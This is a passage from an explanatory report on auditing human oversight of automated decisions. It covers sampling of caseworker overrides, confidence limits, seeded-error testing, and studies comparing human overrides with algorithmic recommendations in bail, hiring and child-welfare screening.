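These sizes are for a tolerable rate of 5%. With 153 records and three defects allowed, an office with a true defect rate of 2% would pass about 63% of the time. An office that expects a few defects should choose the larger sample from the start.

### Three defects in 60

Suppose the auditor draws 60 overrides and finds three incomplete rationales. The sample's defect rate is 5%, which equals the tolerable rate. That isn't enough for a pass, because 5% is only the best single estimate, and the true rate could easily be higher.

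To find out how much higher, the auditor looks for the defect rate at which a sample would contain three defects or fewer only 5% of the time. This is the exact upper confidence limit, and it is the value of *p* that solves

(1 − *p*)⁶⁰ + 60*p*(1 − *p*)⁵⁹ + 1,770*p*²(1 − *p*)⁵⁸ + 34,220*p*³(1 − *p*)⁵⁷ = 0.05.

The four terms are the probabilities of finding zero, one, two and three defects. The coefficients 60, 1,770 and 34,220 are the numbers of ways to choose one, two and three records from 60. Solving the equation by trial and error in a spreadsheet gives 12.4%. The auditor can therefore be 95% confident only that the defect rate is below 12.4%, which is well above the 5% the office wanted to show.

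The same method gives an upper limit of 4.9% for no defects in 60, 7.7% for one and 10.1% for two. In the PCAOB's example, two or more defects in 60 may be too many for a tolerable rate of 5%, but the example doesn't settle whether one is too many. At 95% confidence it is, because the upper limit of 7.7% exceeds 5%. US bank examiners can look up such limits in printed tables, according to the OCC's *Bulletin 2020-56* (2020).

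### Adjusting for only 400 overrides

The formulas so far assume a very large population. With only 400 overrides, each complete rationale the auditor draws slightly raises the share of incomplete ones among those remaining. This makes a run of complete rationales less likely, so it is stronger evidence when it occurs. GAO considers the effect small unless the sample is more than 10% of the population. A sample of 59 is about 15% of the 400 overrides, so the adjustment is worth making.

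A defect rate of 5% means 20 incomplete rationales among the 400. The chance that the first draw is complete is 380/400, the chance that the second is also complete is 379/399, and so on. Multiplying these fractions gives the chance that every draw is complete, which is 5.1% after 54 draws and 4.8% after 55. The auditor therefore needs 55 records instead of 59.

To find the upper limit for three defects in a sample of 60, the auditor tries different numbers of incomplete rationales among the 400. If there were 47, the sample would contain three or fewer 5.3% of the time; if there were 48, 4.7% of the time. The upper limit is therefore 47 of 400, or 11.8%, instead of 12.4%, and the office still fails.

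The saving is small, and it would disappear if managers wanted a separate conclusion for each branch. If the 400 overrides came from five branches with 80 each, the auditor would need 42 records from each branch, or 210 in all. Grading all 400 might then be simpler, and would take about 67 hours.

### Acting on a failed sample

The auditor should first find out why the three rationales were incomplete. The FRC notes that defects often share a feature, such as a type of transaction or a period of time, and that the auditor may then examine every item with that feature. Suppose all three caseworkers chose the code "source data wrong" without naming a document. If 90 of the 400 overrides have that code, the auditor can read all 90, and the office can change the form to require caseworkers to select a document when they choose it.

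Managers may argue that a defect was a one-off and should not count. Under the FRC's standard, one-offs are extremely rare, and the auditor must do extra work to establish with a high degree of certainty that the defect does not represent the other decisions. A manager's statement that the caseworker had a bad day would not be enough.

Drawing more records after a sample fails makes a poor process more likely to pass. Suppose an auditor finds one defect in 59 records, then draws another 34 and passes the office if all of those are complete. The total would be one defect in 93, which is a pass under the table above. But a process with a true defect rate of 5% would have had two chances to pass, raising its chance of passing from 4.8% to 7.5%. GAO considers such extensions generally inappropriate unless the auditor planned for them in advance. The FRC is more permissive and lists a larger sample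 among the possible responses. The office should follow GAO, because an auditor who works for the office may be under pressure to find a pass.

Once the office has fixed the cause, the auditor should draw a new sample from decisions made after the change, because the old sample cannot show whether the new form works.

### Is 10% of the logs a good rule?

The EDPS's checklist for EU institutions includes sampling decision logs at a defined rate, such as 10% of the total. A fixed percentage is a poor way to choose a sample size, although it is easy to explain and apply.

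Precision depends mainly on the number of records sampled. IAASA describes population size as having a negligible effect on sample size when the population is large. The next table shows the upper limit on the defect rate, at 95% confidence, when the auditor finds no defects.

| Records in the population | Size of a 10% sample | Upper limit with the 10% sample | Upper limit with 200 records |
|---|---|---|---|
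| 400 | 40 | 6.8% | 1.0% |
| 2,000 | 200 | 1.4% | 1.4% |
| 20,000 | 2,000 | 0.14% | 1.5% |
| 2,000,000 | 200,000 | 0.0014% | 1.5% |

A sample of 200 gives nearly the same precision for 20,000 records as for two million. A 10% sample is too small for the benefits office's 400 overrides. Even if all 40 sampled rationales were complete, the office could not conclude that the defect rate is below 5%. For a national agency with two million decisions, the same percentage would mean grading 200,000 records, far more than it needs to estimate a rate.

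The EDPS gives 10% only as an example, and an institution that also followed its item on analysing all overrides would not rely on a 10% sample of them. But an organisation that copied only the percentage would check too few records when it has few and more than it needs to when it has many.

### Random samples and targeted samples

An auditor who knows where problems are likely may want to look there first. In the benefits office, the auditor might check overrides that a caseworker decided within a minute of opening the file, or claims where the income was just over the limit. Targeting finds more defects for the same effort, but the results do not give the defect rate for the whole office. The OCC's *Sampling Methodologies* allows US bank examiners to use a sample chosen by judgement to inform their conclusions, but not to make inferences about the entire population.

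The sample-size tables in the OCC's fair-lending handbook are for targeted samples. When examiners suspect that a bank refuses applicants from one group too readily, they compare that group's refusals with another group's approvals. They review every refusal if there are 5 to 50, a sample of 51 to 100 if there are 51 to 150, and a sample of 75 to 150 if there are more than 150. They choose the files by judgement, concentrating on applicants who were neither clearly qualified nor clearly unqualified. Refused applicants count as "marginal" in this way if, for example, they almost met the requirement or the bank refused them unusually fast.

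In the earlier lending example, officers refused 190 applicants from group B, including 24 long-standing customers. A random sample of 75 of those refusals would include about nine of these customers. An examiner who looked for refused applicants with a strength that had helped other applicants could pick out all 24, and would have a much stronger case.

| | Auditing standards | Fair-lending tables |
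|---|---|---|
| Question | Is the defect rate below the tolerable rate? | Did the bank treat similar applicants differently? |
| Selection | Random, if the auditor wants to calculate a confidence limit | By judgement, from marginal cases |
| Typical size | 45 to 60 records if the auditor expects no defects | 75 to 150 refusals when there are more than 150, plus approvals for comparison |
| One defect | May be acceptable if the sample is large enough | One clear instance is an apparent violation |

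The last row shows why one kind of sample can't replace the other. An auditor can tolerate a few incomplete rationales, but the OCC treats a clear instance of different treatment as an apparent violation, even if the comparison involves only two files.

Both approaches allow less testing where other safeguards are strong. The FDIC lets examiners reduce the sample if a bank has good measures to prevent discrimination. GAO lets auditors test 32 transactions instead of 58 for compliance with a law if the agency's own checks are effective. The benefits office should be careful with this reasoning, because human review is the safeguard it is testing.

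An auditor can combine the two kinds of sample by putting the suspicious records in a separate stratum. Suppose caseworkers decided 40 of the 400 overrides in under a minute. The auditor grades all 40 and finds 14 incomplete rationales, then grades a random sample of 60 from the other 360 and finds three more. Three in 60 is 5%, which suggests about 18 incomplete rationales among the 360. The estimated total is 14 + 18 = 32, or 8% of the 400. Pooling the two samples would overstate the rate at 17% (17 of 100 records), because the suspicious records make up 40% of those graded but only 10% of all overrides.

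### Sampling acceptances

An audit of overrides alone cannot find the errors that caseworkers missed, because caseworkers accepted those recommendations. In the earlier example where every override was correct, the caseworkers still accepted 600 wrong recommendations. The override records would have looked just as good if the caseworkers had accepted 60 or 2,000.

Acceptances take longer to check. Many have no rationale to grade, so the auditor has to work out from the file what the decision should have been, preferably before seeing what the software recommended. If that takes half an hour per case, 200 acceptances take 100 hours. Errors planted among real cases are quicker to check because the auditor already knows the right answer, but the auditor can't learn from them how many wrong decisions reached real claimants.

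The sample also has to be large enough to catch fairly rare errors. If 600 of the 19,600 acceptances are wrong, a random sample of 59 has a 16% chance of containing none of them. For a sample of 200, the chance is about 0.2%.

Suppose the auditor re-examines 60 overrides and 200 acceptances and finds these wrong decisions:

| Stratum | Decisions | Sampled | Wrong in sample | Rate | Estimated wrong decisions |
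|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Overrides | 400 | 60 | 12 | 20% | 80 |
| Acceptances | 19,600 | 200 | 7 | 3.5% | 686 |
| All | 20,000 | 260 | 19 | 3.8% (weighted) | 766 |

To estimate the rate for the whole office, the auditor weights each stratum's rate by its share of all decisions:

(0.02 × 20%) + (0.98 × 3.5%) ≈ 3.8%.

Dividing the 19 wrong decisions by the 260 sampled would give 7.3%, almost twice as high, because overrides are 23% of the sample but only 2% of the office's decisions. Weighting matters less when the strata have similar error rates. In the Boston study of kidney alerts, for example, the frequent overriders did about as well as the other clinicians.

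In the benefits office, an override is almost six times as likely to be wrong as an acceptance. But acceptances account for about 90% of the estimated wrong decisions because there are so many more of them. An audit of overrides alone would therefore miss most of the errors.

The estimate for acceptances is still rough. With seven errors in 200, the 95% confidence interval runs from 1.4% to 7.1%, or from about 280 to 1,390 wrong acceptances. Halving the interval's width would take a sample of about 800 acceptances. Sampling more overrides would hardly improve the estimate for the whole office, because nearly all of its uncertainty comes from the acceptances.

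If the auditor can check only 200 acceptances, it may be better to split the sample by how much harm an error would do. The EDPS suggests in its checklist that samples include different types of outcome, such as positive and negative decisions. Suppose 1,600 of the accepted recommendations stopped a payment and 18,000 continued one. A simple random sample of 200 would contain only about 16 of the stopped payments. The auditor could instead draw 100 from each group and weight the results. The estimate for all acceptances might be a little less precise, but the office would learn much more about the decisions that took away people's income.

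## How can real review be told from a formality?

Suppose two benefits offices, North and South, each review 20,000 recommendations a quarter, of which 1,000 are wrong. Caseworkers in each office override 400. In North, 360 of the overrides correct a wrong recommendation, but in South only 20 do, about as many as would be expected if caseworkers had chosen cases at random.

| | North | South |
|---|---|---|
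| Override rate | 2% | 2% |
| Wrong recommendations overridden | 360 of 1,000 (36%) | 20 of 1,000 (2%) |
| Correct recommendations overridden | 40 of 19,000 (0.2%) | 380 of 19,000 (2%) |
| Wrong decisions after review | 680 | 1,360 |

Without review, each office would have made 1,000 wrong decisions. North's caseworkers reduced that number by about a third, and South's raised it by more than a third, although both offices had the same override rate.

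### Measuring how well reviewers tell right from wrong

Psychologists use signal detection theory to study how well people distinguish two kinds of case. Langer, Baum and Schlicker (2024), in *Effective Human Oversight of AI-Based Systems*, apply it to people who oversee AI. In its terms, overriding a wrong recommendation is a "hit" and overriding a correct one is a "false alarm". A measure called d′ ("d-prime") combines the two rates:

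d′ = z(hit rate) − z(false-alarm rate).

Here z converts a proportion into a position on a bell curve, measured in standard deviations from the middle. A proportion of 50% gives 0, and 2% gives about −2.05. The two offices' results are:

- North: z(0.36) − z(0.0021) = −0.36 + 2.86 = 2.50
- South: z(0.02) − z(0.02) = 0

A d′ of 0 means that caseworkers override correct recommendations as often as wrong ones, so South's oversight is only nominal.

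d′ separates caseworkers' ability to spot errors from their willingness to override. Suppose North's managers encourage caseworkers to act on weaker doubts, and they now override 69% of wrong recommendations and 2.3% of correct ones. The override rate rises to 5.6%, but d′ is still about 2.5. The number of wrong decisions rises from 680 to about 750, because the extra overrides of correct recommendations outnumber the extra overrides of wrong ones.

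The change could still be worthwhile if the extra hits save people's income and the extra false alarms cause only small overpayments. Gaube, Langer and colleagues (2026), in *Keeping an Eye on AI*, judge oversight by how much it reduces the likelihood and severity of harm, which a count of errors does not measure. The formula also assumes that caseworkers' doubts follow two bell curves of equal width, one for wrong recommendations and one for correct ones. This may not hold in practice, so an office should report the hit and false-alarm rates alongside d′.

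A bigger difficulty is that a real office can only estimate these rates. Based on the earlier audit of 60 overrides and 200 acceptances, an estimated 320 of the 400 overrides were right and 686 acceptances were wrong, so caseworkers caught 320 of about 1,006 errors, or 32%. The confidence interval for wrong acceptances is wide, so the share caught could be anywhere from 19% to 53%, even before allowing for uncertainty about the overrides.

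### Fixed limits on the override rate

Some organisations set a limit on the override rate anyway. The Texas Commission on Jail Standards' *Classification Audit Worksheet* is a form for checking how jails assign inmates to custody levels. The auditor answers four yes-or-no questions about each inmate, including whether staff used an override. On the form, an override rate is acceptable if it is below 15% of the jail's population. The form gives no reason for the 15% limit and has no question about whether any of the overrides were justified.

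North and South would both pass this test, as would an office that never overrode anything. An upper limit can still prompt a useful review of the scoring form. But if the form were wrong about 20% of inmates, good staff would exceed the limit. Adding a lower limit would not help much, because staff could meet it by overriding at random, as they do in South.

A high acceptance rate is just as hard to interpret. *TechDispatch on human oversight of automated decision-making* (EDPS, 2025) describes an audit of VioGén, which Spanish police use to assess the risk of domestic violence. Officers followed the system's recommendations in 95% of cases. The EDPS accepts that this may reflect trust in the tool, but also sees it as a reason to question whether officers were using their own judgement. To find out, an auditor would need to know how often the system was wrong and whether those were the cases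 in which officers overrode it.

### Time spent and files opened

Review time can show that a caseworker did not check a case, but it can't show that they did. Suppose an auditor times experienced caseworkers and finds that none can open and read a payslip in under 40 seconds. Caseworkers accepted 1,600 recommendations to stop a payment, 500 of them in less time than that. Nobody can have checked a payslip in those 500 cases. In the other 1,100, some caseworkers may have read the file carefully, while others may have left it open while they answered the phone.

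The minimum time also depends on the task. The EDPS points out that confirming that a picture shows a person driving takes less time than judging whether it shows an offence. Within one task, the variation in time may be more informative than the average. If caseworkers spend six minutes on claims with conflicting income figures and one minute on simple claims, they are probably noticing the conflict. If they spend three minutes on both, they may be missing it. A compulsory minimum time would ruin this measure, because caseworkers could wait before clicking.

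A log of opened documents has a similar weakness. In the claim where the payroll feed counted a wage twice, a caseworker could find the mistake from the payslip but not from the feed. A caseworker who accepted the recommendation without opening the payslip probably relied on the same faulty data as the software, but one who opened it may still not have read it. A document log provides evidence only about the first of Gaube and colleagues' three conditions for successful monitoring, which are that people have the right information, notice it, and interpret it correctly.

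### Differences between caseworkers

If the software assigns cases at random, caseworkers who apply the same standard should have similar override rates. Suppose ten caseworkers each review 2,000 recommendations and override an average of 40. If they differed only by chance, about 95% of caseworkers would make between 28 and 52 overrides. If one made 6 and another made 95, a claimant's chance of an override would depend heavily on which caseworker reviewed the case.

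The auditor would then need to find out which caseworker was doing the job well. The one with 95 overrides might be careless or the only one who reads payslips. The ICO recommends a process for reviewing and overturning past decisions in case an organisation has "one rogue human reviewer", but a high or low override rate alone does not identify that reviewer.

Small differences between caseworkers' override counts are not reassuring either. If every caseworker in South overrode a random 2% of their cases, they would all have about 40 overrides and look consistent.

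### Deciding again without the recommendation

A more direct check is to have a second caseworker decide a sample of cases from the original files, without seeing the recommendation or the first caseworker's decision. The Houston Forensic Science Center, a crime laboratory in Texas, does something similar with firearms evidence. A second examiner normally sees the first examiner's notes and conclusions, but in a "blind verification" the laboratory hides them. *Implementation of a Blind Quality Control Program in a Forensic Laboratory* (Hundl, Neuman and colleagues, 2019) reports that the two examiners initially reached different conclusions in 8 of 40 blind verifications and settled all eight by discussion. The examiners knew they were taking part, so they may have been more careful than usual.

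When a second caseworker disagrees with a decision that the first accepted, either of them could be wrong. Suppose second caseworkers re-decide 200 accepted cases and disagree with the software in 30. A senior colleague investigates these and finds that the software was wrong in 7 and the second caseworkers were wrong in the other 23. Treating all 30 as careless acceptances would make the original reviews look far worse than they were. The colleague should also check some of the 170 agreements, because a second caseworker can make the same mistake as the software.

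This method can help explain errors as well as count them. The EDPS recommends in its checklist that institutions periodically test how staff decide without the system's support. If caseworkers spot doubled wages when they work alone but miss them when they see a recommendation, automation bias is a likely cause. If they miss them either way, they probably need training in reading payslips.

### Designing seeded errors

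To create a seeded error, the office takes a case it has already investigated, attaches a wrong recommendation, and places the case in a caseworker's queue. It then records whether the caseworker overrides the recommendation.

Langer, Lazar and Baum (2025), in *How to Test for Compliance with Human Oversight Requirements in AI Regulation?*, contrast this kind of testing with checklists. A checklist can confirm that an office has trained its caseworkers and given them an override button, but not that the caseworkers detect errors. Tests can show whether they do, but testing requires expertise and money, and the results may not apply to another setting. It is also unclear how often to repeat the tests, for example after a software update or a change of staff. Langer and colleagues suggest starting with a checklist and adding tests if the results are unclear.

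The seeded errors should resemble the errors that audits have found, in roughly the same proportions. They should include wrong recommendations both to continue and to stop a payment. Each file must contain the evidence a caseworker needs to find the error. The office should also record whether the caseworker's stated reason identifies the seeded error, because a caseworker can rightly reject a recommendation for an irrelevant reason, as some of the students did with flawed AI suggestions.

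Someone other than the designer of a test should check its expected answer. In Houston, an analyst reported methamphetamine in a test sample that should have contained only cocaine. The analyst was right, because the staff who prepared the sample had contaminated it.

Seeded errors measure only how often caseworkers catch wrong recommendations (the hit rate). A caseworker who overrode every recommendation would catch every seeded error, and people who trust a system too little may override accurate outputs (*On the Quest for Effectiveness in Human Oversight*, 2024). The office therefore also needs to know how often caseworkers override correct recommendations (the false-alarm rate). It can estimate this by re-examining real overrides or by adding test cases with correct recommendations.

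The ICO lists a different test, "mystery shopping", as an option to consider, not as an expectation. The organisation provides deliberately misleading information "if the human disagrees with the AI". Taken literally, that wording means the test starts after the reviewer has objected. For example, after a caseworker correctly overrides a decision, the office might send a false message that the employer has confirmed the higher wage, and see whether the caseworker checks the payslip again. This would test whether caseworkers stand by a justified doubt, whereas a seeded error tests whether they notice the problem. The ICO may have meant an ordinary seeded error and worded it badly.

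### How many seeded errors?

The number depends on what the office wants to know. The table uses 95% confidence for the last three rows.

| Question | Seeded errors needed |
|---|---|
| Are caseworkers doing better than chance? | 20, with at least 3 caught |
| What share do they catch, to within about ten percentage points? | About 100 |
| Do they catch more than 80%? | 14, all caught |
| Do they catch more than 90%? | 29, all caught |

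Twenty seeded errors would be enough to distinguish North from South, because North would catch at least three of them about 99% of the time and South would do so less than 1% of the time. Estimating North's hit rate takes more seeded errors. If its caseworkers caught 36 of 100, the 95% confidence interval would run from about 27% to 46%.

These numbers are for a whole office. If ten caseworkers received ten seeded errors each, and each had a true hit rate of 36%, there would be about a 55% chance that at least one caseworker caught no more than one error. A manager who disciplined that person would be punishing them for bad luck. The EDPS advises institutions to respond to failures by reviewing the system rather than looking for someone to blame. This matters especially for seeded errors because caseworkers who fear the tests may start overriding too much.

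The Houston laboratory aims for test cases equal to 5% of its monthly casework. At that rate, a benefits office with 20,000 recommendations a quarter would seed 1,000 errors, as many as the real ones. Seeding 100 would cost less and change the caseworkers' work less.

### How testing changes what reviewers notice

People tend to miss things they rarely see, and planting more of them can help. *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* (Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues, 2026) tested this with students who searched screens of Ls for a T, which appeared in only 10% of ordinary trials. The researchers added 50 test trials that always contained a T and told students afterwards where it was. Students then found more Ts in the ordinary trials, without reporting more that were not there.

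In a second experiment, students looked for either a T or an O. When all the test trials contained the same letter, students became better at finding that letter but not the other one. An office that seeds only doubled wages may therefore teach its caseworkers to look for doubled wages, without learning whether they notice an out-of-date household record. Searching for letters is much simpler than reviewing a claim, but the result is a good reason to vary the seeded errors.

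A third experiment used an eye tracker to find out why students missed targets. With test trials, the hit rate in ordinary trials rose from 68.0% to 75.6%. The share of targets missed because students never looked at them fell from 17.8% to 12.5%, but students became no better at recognising the targets they did look at. They took no longer to decide that a target was absent, so an auditor who measured only time would have missed the improvement.

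An office can do a rough version of the same analysis with a document log. The auditor can check whether caseworkers who missed a seeded error had opened the document that revealed it. If most had not, the office could display the payslip next to the recommendation. Otherwise, it should find out why they overlooked or misread the figures.

### Protecting real people

The EDPS recommends regular "anomaly injections", but only when they do not affect individuals or impair staff's work. It also advises institutions to record how accurately and quickly staff respond.

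The safest way to seed an error is to put it in an invented claim. The office can copy a closed claim, change the personal details and figures, and tell only the test team which cases are tests. Once the caseworker decides, the software must stop the case before it reaches the payment system or generates a letter. Seeding a wrong recommendation in a live claim is much riskier, because a real person could lose their income if the caseworker accepted it and the safeguard failed. Invented claims still take caseworkers' time away from real claimants. At seven minutes each, 100 of them would take almost 12 hours.

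A test case can also spread into other systems. In Houston, staff volunteers provide fingerprints for test cases, and the laboratory has registered these prints in a local police database under invented names. To keep them out of state and federal databases, it uses them only in test cases involving property and non-violent crimes, because its examiners search prints from those crimes only in the local database. A caseworker might similarly report an invented claimant for fraud or try to contact the claimant's employer, so the test team needs to answer the employer's phone and intercept any fraud report.

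### Reviewers who recognise a test

People may work differently when they know they are being tested. Hundl and colleagues describe a 1977 study in which forensic laboratories missed real detections and reported false ones more often on hidden tests than on announced ones. A hidden test is therefore more informative, as long as the people being tested don't recognize it.

Between September 2015 and December 2018, the Houston laboratory completed 861 hidden tests, not counting the blind verifications that examiners knew about. Analysts' work on all of them was satisfactory, and they reported recognising 51 as tests, or about 6%. Some noticed that the handwriting on a form was too neat for a police officer, or that several cases had consecutive numbers. One analyst found fingerprints on parts of a crowbar that nobody would normally hold. A firearms examiner thought that a gun "smelled familiar"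 and correctly guessed that it was a test, although she had never examined that gun.

In response, the laboratory made its tests more realistic. Staff wrote less neatly, sometimes with the wrong hand, and obtained drugs that the police were about to destroy. The laboratory also gave analysts a coffee-shop gift card for identifying a test and charged them $1 for a wrong guess. Analysts had to explain what had given the test away, which helped the laboratory improve the next one. But this made analysts unusually alert to tests. They may also have recognised more than 51, since they may have kept some suspicions to themselves.

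A benefits office could copy the reward and report recognised tests separately. Suppose its caseworkers catch 50 of 100 seeded errors, including 20 that they recognise as tests. They catch 30 of the other 80, or 37.5%, which is a better estimate of how they handle real cases than the overall 50%.

### Results from airport screening

Many countries require airports to use threat image projection, which inserts a stored image of a bomb, gun or knife into the X-ray image of a passenger's bag. The screener finds out immediately whether they caught it. Under EU rules, screeners whose hit rate is too low must retrain and pass a test before they return to work.

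Riz à Porta, Sterchi and Schwaninger (2022), in *How Realistic Is Threat Image Projection for X-ray Baggage Screening?*, found an average hit rate of 88% at one European airport. They then asked 51 screeners to rate a sample of 600 test images. The screeners judged 34% unrealistic because the object's position seemed impossible or because nobody would hide a weapon that way, for example by laying a gun on top of a small purse. Unrealistic images were more common when the system placed the object among loose items in a tray (65%) than inside a bag (8%).

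Riz à Porta and colleagues conclude that the hit rate probably overstates how often screeners would detect a real threat. If screeners had caught every unrealistic image, they would have caught only about 82% of the realistic ones. Even that figure may be too high, because a terrorist would hide a weapon more carefully than the software does. The hit rate is more useful for comparisons, since screeners who do well on the test images also tend to do well on certification tests. A benefits office should likewise rely on its hit rate more to track changes than to estimate the share of real errors it catches.

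The results also have to be complete. In the United States, the Transportation Security Administration (TSA) retrains screeners whose monthly score falls below a target, according to a 2016 report by the Government Accountability Office (GAO). But the GAO found that airports had not sent all their results to the TSA's national database, which limited the agency's ability to use them to improve training. By November 2016 the TSA had issued new procedures to every airport.

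### How company auditors test a manager's review

Auditors of US companies face a similar problem with "management review controls", in which a manager looks over a set of figures and investigates anything unusual. According to the PCAOB's *Staff Audit Practice Alert No. 11* (2013), checking that somebody signed off a review "provides little or no evidence by itself" that the review was effective. Finding no errors in the accounts doesn't show that it was effective either, since there may have been none for the manager to catch.

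The alert gives the example of a company with four branches. Every month, each branch's financial controller compares the branch's expenses with the previous year's and with the forecast, investigates differences above a set threshold, and discusses them with the chief financial officer. To test this review, the auditor obtains the figures that a controller used, repeats the analysis, and compares the results. The auditor also checks what the controller and the chief financial officer did about any mistakes they found.

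Most of these checks have an equivalent in the benefits office:

| Check on a manager's review | Equivalent in the benefits office |
|---|---|
| Is the threshold for investigating a difference low enough? | Do the instructions tell caseworkers to investigate the kinds of error that occur? |
| Does the manager have the necessary competence and authority? | Can the caseworker interpret a payslip and change the decision? |
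| Are the reports that the manager uses complete and accurate? | Does the screen show all the relevant documents? |
| Does the auditor find the same differences when repeating the analysis? | Does a second caseworker reach the same decision from the file? |
| Did the manager correct the mistakes? | Did the caseworker ask the employer to correct the payroll feed? |

The first check can reveal a fault that caseworkers could not overcome by being careful. Suppose the office tells them to open the payslip only if the claimant's income is within 20% of the limit, on the theory that mistakes matter most in close cases. With a limit of €1,400, they would open it for incomes up to €1,680. The doubled wage produced an income of €2,310, so a caseworker who followed the instructions would not have found the mistake. Auditors distinguish between a control's design and its operation, and here the design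 is at fault. Seeded errors would show that caseworkers miss doubled wages, but the auditor would have to read the instructions to learn why.

The office should set a stricter standard than a company auditor would. Company auditors check whether a review would catch errors large enough to make the accounts misleading, so they can accept a review that misses small ones. A single wrongly stopped payment would barely affect a benefits agency's accounts, but it could leave a household unable to pay its rent.

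## Do human overrides make decisions better?

Even an override with a complete rationale can be a mistake. To find out whether overrides help, an organisation has to compare their results with what would have happened if the software's recommendations had stood. The benefits office can do this fairly easily, because the file usually shows whether a claimant's income is over the limit. The comparison is much harder when software predicts behaviour, such as whether a borrower will repay.

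### Outcomes that nobody sees

EU law requires some banks to analyze overridden loans, but this analysis leaves out applicants whom the bank refused, because nobody knows whether they would have repaid. Researchers call this the "selective labels" problem, because the outcome (the label) exists only for people who were selected. *Bridging Prediction and Intervention Problems in Social Systems* (2025) explains that in bail decisions, detaining a defendant prevents anyone from observing the outcome that a risk score predicts, such as a missed court date.

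Suppose software recommends releasing 800 of 1,000 defendants before trial. A judge also releases 800, but not quite the same ones.

| Software | Judge | Defendants | Later misconduct |
|---|---|---|---|
| Release | Release | 700 | 98 |
| Detain | Release | 100 | 25 |
| Release | Detain | 100 | Unknown |
| Detain | Detain | 100 | Not needed for the comparison |

Misconduct here means missing a court date or being arrested for a new crime. The misconduct rate under the judge's decisions is 123 of 800, or 15.4%. Under the software's decisions, it would have been 98 plus the unknown number from the third row, divided by 800. The judge therefore did better only if more than 25 of the 100 defendants in that row would have misbehaved.

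One shortcut is to assume that those 100 resembled the 700 whom both would release, 14% of whom misbehaved. The software's rate would then be 14%, and the judge would look worse. But if the judge detained them because of credible threats to witnesses, perhaps 40 would have misbehaved. That would raise the software's rate to 17.3%, and the judge would look better. The shortcut assumes that the judge knew nothing useful, which is the point in dispute. *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) identifies this as a particular difficulty when decision-makers see information that is missing from the data.

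Another approach is to ask experts to guess the missing outcomes. *Learning Under Treatment-Induced Label Indeterminacy with Expert Annotations of Counterfactual Outcomes* (2026) does this for predictions of neurological recovery, where treatment decisions determine whether doctors observe the outcome. It uses ordinary accuracy measures for cases where the outcome is certain and expert guesses for the rest. The guesses are imperfect, and an expert may make the same mistakes as the original reviewer.

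Even a known outcome is weak evidence of whether a single override was right. A creditworthy borrower can lose a job the week after getting a loan, and *Sensitivity to Subjective Expected Utility Maximization* (2026) distinguishes good outcomes from good decisions. Luck matters less over thousands of cases, so the most informative studies are large.

### Bail judges

The most careful of these studies, *Algorithmic Recommendations and Human Discretion* (Angelova, Dobbie and Yang, 2023), examined 37,855 bail cases that 62 judges decided in a large mid-Atlantic US city between October 2016 and March 2020. The software scored each defendant's risk of misconduct and recommended release or detention. Judges overrode 12% of recommendations to release and 54% of those to detain, or 18% overall.

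The researchers handled the missing outcomes using the court's rota, which assigned judges to cases almost at random, so each judge saw a similar mix of defendants. Some judges released nearly everyone below a given risk score, so few outcomes were missing for those defendants. For each score, the researchers plotted the judges' misconduct rates against their release rates and extended the line to a release rate of 100%. The value at that point estimated what the misconduct rate would have been if the court had released everyone up to that score.

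They then compared each judge with the software at the same release rate. Without this step, a lenient judge could look unskilled just for releasing more people.

At their existing release rates, the judges' decisions led to a misconduct rate 2.4 percentage points higher than the software's recommendations would have. An estimated 90% of judges did worse than the software, and 69% did worse than if they had chosen defendants at random. The 69% estimate is less certain, with a standard error of 14 percentage points. The results depend heavily on extending those lines correctly, because assuming the best or the worst about every detained defendant would have put the share of judges who did worse than the software anywhere between 0% and 98%. Several other ways of extending them gave similar results.

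The remaining 10% of judges did better than the software. They overrode it about as often as their colleagues did, and had similar experience and political affiliations. Former police officers were about 25 percentage points less likely to be in the better group, but no other characteristic tested predicted skill.

The difference seems to lie in private information, facts that a judge sees but the software does not use. The researchers tested this with a model that predicted the judges' release decisions from the software's data alone. If a judge's private information were worthless, the model should do as well as the judge without it. The better judges outperformed the model, and the others did worse.

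In a survey, the better judges gave more weight to mental health, substance abuse and financial resources when setting bail, while the weaker judges gave more weight to demographic factors such as race. The weaker judges also detained more low-risk defendants after hearing a case in which another defendant had been arrested for serious violence while on release, but misconduct did not detectably fall.

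They also gave too much weight to out-of-state addresses. A rationale such as "the defendant lives in another state" is specific, easy to verify and based on a fact the software did not use. It could pass a completeness checklist even if the override was a bad decision.

The study holds each judge's release rate fixed, so it does not show how many people a court should detain. *Experimental Evaluation of Algorithm-Assisted Human Decision-Making* (2020) analyses early data from a randomised trial of a different pretrial score and suggests that the score's recommendations may be harsher than necessary. Judges who override them to release more defendants could therefore be right even if a few more defendants miss court.

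Public scrutiny does not seem to improve bail judges' overrides. Angelova, Dobbie and Yang (2024) report in *Algorithmic Recommendations When the Stakes Are High* that judges facing re-election followed recommendations to detain much more often just before the vote. Misconduct rates hardly changed, and the judges soon returned to their usual practice.

### Hiring managers

*Discretion in Hiring* (Hoffman, Kahn and Li, 2018) studied 15 firms that introduced a test for applicants to low-skilled service jobs. Managers saw whether each applicant had scored in the highest, middle or lowest group, according to the National Bureau of Economic Research's summary, *Testing versus Manager Discretion in Hiring*. Managers could still hire whomever they wanted. The firms adopted the test at different times across 131 locations, which let the researchers compare hiring with and without it. People hired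 with the test stayed about 15% longer.

Nobody could observe how long a rejected applicant would have stayed, so the researchers compared managers who had similar applicants to choose from. Managers who more often overruled the test hired people who left sooner on average. If they had overruled it because they noticed something useful, their hires should have stayed longer.

How long a worker stays is an incomplete measure of a good hire, since a manager might reasonably prefer somebody who works hard for a year to somebody who does little for three. The result also concerns managers' averages, so some individual exceptions may have been good. It did not hold among the bail judges, whose override rates did not predict their skill.

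### Child-welfare workers and faulty scores

The clearest evidence that reviewers can help comes from a software fault in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, where workers on a child-welfare hotline decide which reports of possible abuse or neglect to investigate. From August 2016, software gave most reports a score from 1 to 20, based on records such as a family's earlier contact with the welfare and justice systems. If the predicted risk that a child would be removed from home was high enough, the system labelled an investigation "mandatory", and a worker needed a supervisor's approval to decline it.

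For a time, some database queries wrongly returned zeros, so some of the scores workers saw were too low or too high. *A Case for Humans-in-the-Loop* (De-Arteaga, Fogliato and Chouldechova, 2020) recalculated the scores and compared them with the workers' decisions in a dataset of 11,802 referrals.

When the displayed score was between 11 and 15, workers investigated almost 60% of families whose score was too low and only about 30% of the others. If they had relied only on the displayed score, they would have treated families with the same score alike. The investigations generally supported their choices. Social workers opened a case for more than half of the investigated families whose score was too low, compared with 15% of the others.

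Workers were less successful at resisting scores that were too high. They investigated 66% of all families the system labelled mandatory, and 57% of those labelled mandatory only because of the fault.

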